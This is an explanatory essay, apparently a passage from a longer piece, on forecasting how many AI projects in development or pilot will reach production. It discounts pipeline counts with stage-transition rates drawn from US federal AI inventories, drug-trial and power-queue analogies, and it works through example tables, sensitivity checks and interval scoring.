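Drug trials and power projects enter public records before their outcomes are known. US law has required companies to register clinical trials since 2007, and developers must apply before connecting a power station. Each kind of project also has a clear endpoint, either a regulator's approval or the start of commercial operation. A bank, however, can start and end an AI pilot without telling anyone, and if the pilot succeeds, people may disagree about whether the tool is in production.

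The best public record of AI projects, the federal inventories, is also very short. Das and colleagues could follow only 150 uses across all three inventories from 2023 to 2025. The inventories are annual, so they go out of date quickly. In July 2026, for example, the Department of Homeland Security retired four uses in its own update, including Hurricane Score, a tool used in case management.

An incomplete record can still be useful. The power data lack a withdrawal date for about half of all withdrawn requests and a study stage for about half of all records. Researchers can still calculate completion rates because they know when most projects applied and how they ended. Das and colleagues recommend permanent identifiers, links between entries that agencies rename, merge or split, and a log of changes to the questions. With these additions, anyone could recalculate the federal rates each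 year.

### The method in steps

1. Fix what counts as deployed, and by what date. For the motor insurer's claims tool, that might mean routine use by every claims office in one country.
2. Restate the figure as a number of projects at each stage. A share of firms cannot be discounted this way. Remove duplicates too: PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, appears twice in the 2025 federal inventory, under two different bureaus.
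3. Apply yearly rates to each stage for moving on, waiting and cancellation.
4. Subtract the deployed tools that their owners will retire.
5. Add projects that will start after the survey and tools that will go into use without ever being in the pipeline.
6. Widen the range to allow for bad labels, biased samples and projects that fail together.
7. Write the forecast down and score it when the date arrives.

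### A worked example

An organisation might have 50 projects in development, 20 in pilot and 30 in production. The yearly rates used here come from the matched federal inventories of 2024 and 2025, and leave out uses whose 2025 stage is unknown. The example treats "development" as the federal pre-deployment stage. Agencies deployed 14.3% of pre-deployment uses in a year, so the 50 projects in development should produce 7.2 tools in production within a year.

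| Stage on the survey date | In development a year later | In pilot | In production | Retired or cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in development | 25.7 | 4.9 | 7.2 | 12.2 |
| 20 in pilot | 2.6 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| 30 in production | 0.9 | 0.3 | 24.5 | 4.4 |
| Total | 29.2 | 12.8 | 37.9 | 20.2 |

The production column contains the forecast. The pipeline supplies 7.2 + 6.3 = 13.5 tools, and 24.5 of the original 30 survive, which makes about 38. (The rows and columns add up to slightly more than they should because of rounding.)

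Applying the same rates to the new totals gives 29.2 × 14.3% + 12.8 × 31.3% + 37.9 × 81.7% ≈ 39 tools in production in the second year, and repeating the calculation gives 37 in the third. By then about seven tools a year are leaving production, either retired or sent back to an earlier stage, while only about five arrive from a shrinking pipeline. Assuming that every project would succeed and none would be retired would have produced a forecast of 100.

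### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Any increase or decrease in a rate is offset by an equal change in the share of projects that stay at the same stage.

| Change to the example | In production after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 39 | 37 |
| Deployment rates cut by half | 31 | 30 | 28 |
| Deployment rates raised by half | 45 | 46 | 43 |
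| Cancellations before deployment cut by half | 38 | 41 | 40 |
| Cancellations before deployment raised by half | 38 | 38 | 34 |
| Retirements from production cut by half | 40 | 44 | 44 |
| Retirements from production raised by half | 36 | 35 | 31 |
| 30 new projects a year | 38 | 43 | 48 |
| Five ready-made tools a year | 43 | 48 | 49 |

Cancellations before deployment matter least, although most arguments about failing pilots focus on them. Halving these cancellations adds only three tools after three years, because most of the projects spared are still waiting or have since been cancelled. Retirements get much less attention but have about twice the effect.

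Starting thirty new projects a year would keep the pipeline at roughly its original size, but after three years it would add fewer tools than introducing five ready-made ones a year. This is because a ready-made tool starts in production and has an 82% chance of still being there a year later, while a new project, at federal rates, has a 14% chance of being in production after a year. Including both gives 43, 53 and 60 tools after one, two and three years.

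The result for new projects assumes that none goes live before its first annual count, which is wrong in many firms. If 37% (the share in S&P Global's 2026 survey) of each year's 30 new projects were in production by year-end, the three-year total would be about 65, even if none of the other new projects ever went live and the organisation bought nothing ready-made.

Only about 20 of the tools in production after three years come from the 70 projects in the original pipeline. A one-year forecast can rely mainly on the existing pipeline, but a three-year forecast depends heavily on projects that have not started yet. A forecaster should therefore ask firms how many projects they started last year and how many of those are already in use.

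### Correcting the figures

Some tools that firms list as in production are still pilots. At federal rates, 82% of deployed tools but only 31% of pilots are in production a year later, so each mislabelled pilot inflates the one-year forecast by about half a tool. If six of the 30 tools in the example were still on trial, the forecast would fall from 38 to 35. Firms can also make the opposite error and list an approved system as a pilot. A forecaster can check a sample of entries by asking how many people use each tool and whether anyone still has to decide on its future.

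Survey respondents tend to favour AI, so scaling up their answers can overstate a sector's pipeline. Suppose 200 of a sector's 1,000 insurers answer a survey and report 800 pilots. Multiplying by five gives 4,000 for the sector, but if the insurers that didn't answer run half as many pilots each, the total is 2,400.

The other problem is that firms are optimistic about their own plans, which a forecaster can correct for using the record of earlier plans. For example, UK firms' plans for AI agents in customer communications implied that the share using them would rise from 16% to 34% in a year. If firms achieve two-thirds of that growth, as American banks did with internet banking, the share will reach 28%, compared with the 22% implied by federal pilot rates.

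When projects tend to fail together, the main effect is a wider range of likely outcomes. If the 100 projects in the example succeed or fail independently, the number in production after a year has about an 80% chance of falling between 33 and 43. Suppose instead that they all depend on the same budget, which is equally likely to raise deployment rates by half or cut them by half. The average is still 38, but the 80% range widens to about 28–48.

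Swings nearly that large occur in drug development. Wong and colleagues found that the overall success rate, calculated over three-year periods, fell from 11.2% in 2005 to 5.2% in 2013 before recovering, and that rates in different disease areas mostly moved together. Power projects also fail in groups. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* (2026) reports that the largest withdrawals of 2025 came in the second half of the year, probably in part because of a new federal tax law and because large groups of projects reached a decision deadline at the same time. A bank's pilots could similarly end together after a change of chief executive.

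### Changes in the pipeline

A change in a pipeline can be more informative than its size, because errors that stay constant cancel out. If a bank's list always includes 20 abandoned pilots, a total of 70 overstates the number of live projects by 20, but a rise from 70 to 90 still means 20 more live projects. Natural gas capacity in the power queue rose by 86% in 2025 while solar fell by 19%, according to the American Public Power Association. Most of that gas capacity may never be built, but the figures show that developers have become keener to build gas plants.

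Discounting a pipeline figure this way works only if the rules stay the same. In 2023 the US federal energy regulator ordered higher deposits and stricter proof that developers control their sites, and the Californian grid operator accepted no new requests in 2024. Wilson (2026), in *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, reports that the seven regional grid operators dropped 460 GW from their queues between 2023 and 2026. Nationally, the queue shrank by 12% in 2024 and another 10% in 2025. But four large grid operators signed agreements for record amounts of capacity in 2025, so the smaller queue didn't mean that construction had collapsed.

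Publishing additions, withdrawals and completions separately shows why a pipeline grew or shrank. Interconnection.fyi counted 2,273 GW in the queue at the start of 2025. New requests added 481 GW, withdrawals removed 733 GW and 50 GW began operating, which left 1,971 GW. A bank that closed 30 old pilots and started 20 would also report a smaller pipeline, and without the separate figures a forecaster couldn't tell it from a bank that had lost interest in AI.

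Changed reporting rules also make the growth of the federal inventory weak evidence. The number of pilots at one agency with unchanged reporting rules and habits would be a better indicator.

### Borrowed rates

A sceptic could object that this precision is false, because the worked example applies data from US agencies in a single, unusual year to an organisation that might be a Swiss insurer. Even in drug development, where companies have run tens of thousands of comparable trials, estimates of the overall success rate range from under 7% to over 14%, and the rates for individual companies and diseases vary even more. *Need for NAMs*, a review of drug failures, collected 60 failure rates from 25 publications, which a forecaster could use to support quite different views.

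The objection is a good reason not to rely on a single number but a weak reason to reject the method, because any forecast from a pipeline needs some conversion rate. Adding the whole pipeline to the tools in use assumes a rate of 100%, and leaving it out assumes zero. It is better to try several sets of comparable projects and see how far the answers differ. The table below varies the share of the 70 pipeline projects that go live and assumes in every row that 24.5 of the 30 existing tools survive.

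| Source of the rate | Share of pipeline deployed in a year | In production after 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| Federal uses, if every missing pipeline entry was abandoned | 11% | 32 |
| Matched federal uses, by stage | 19% | 38 |
| Large banks in the Infosys surveys, if cancellations are yearly | 24% | 41 |
| New initiatives in S&P Global's 2026 survey | 37% | 50 |

None of these sets fits a bank's pipeline perfectly. The Infosys banks are the closest match by sector, but their rate depends on an uncertain reading of the published figures. S&P Global's respondents described new initiatives, which probably included many quick ones, so the survey's rate is likely too high for projects that have been waiting for years. Internet banking's two-thirds rate would give about 71 tools, but those projects were easier.

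A reasonable forecast from this evidence is about 40 tools, with an 80% range of 28 to 50. The range allows for uncertainty about which comparison to use and for a good or bad year that affects all projects together. It also includes 30, the no-change forecast, so the evidence does not rule out a year without growth.

A forecaster with better information should narrow the range. A forecast for a large bank's coding assistants should start in the lower half of the table, while a small insurer's custom models for pricing life insurance probably belong in the upper half. It's best to choose the comparison projects before calculating the result, because anyone who sees the results first will be tempted to pick the one they expected.

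### Scoring the forecast

The forecaster should save the original list of projects, because a later total can hide two errors that cancel out. Suppose the organisation has 41 tools in production a year later, close to the forecast of 40. If only six of them came from the pipeline and the organisation bought ten ready-made, the forecast overestimated how many projects would reach production and underestimated purchases. Counting deployments, retirements, purchases and new projects separately would reveal both errors.

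The forecaster should also compare the discounted forecast with simple alternatives. If the outcome were 41 tools, the discounted forecast would miss by one, the forecast of no change by 11 and the forecast of 100 by 59. If, over several years, discounting did no better than forecasting no change, the forecaster would have little reason to keep doing it.

A score for forecast ranges should reward precision without encouraging overconfidence. One standard measure, the interval score, adds the width of an 80% range to ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. The range of 28 to 50 scores 22 whenever the outcome falls inside it. The narrower range of 33 to 43, which allows only for independent chance variation, scores 10 if the outcome is 41, but 50 if the outcome is 47, which is four above the range.

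One result is weak evidence, since even a good 80% range should miss about one time in five. Separate forecasts for many organisations give a better test. With the federal inventory, anyone could already apply the 2024–25 rates to each agency's 2025 entries, publish the ranges and check them against the next edition. If far fewer than 80% of the outcomes fell inside, the ranges would be too narrow, and if most of the misses were on the same side, the rates would need changing.
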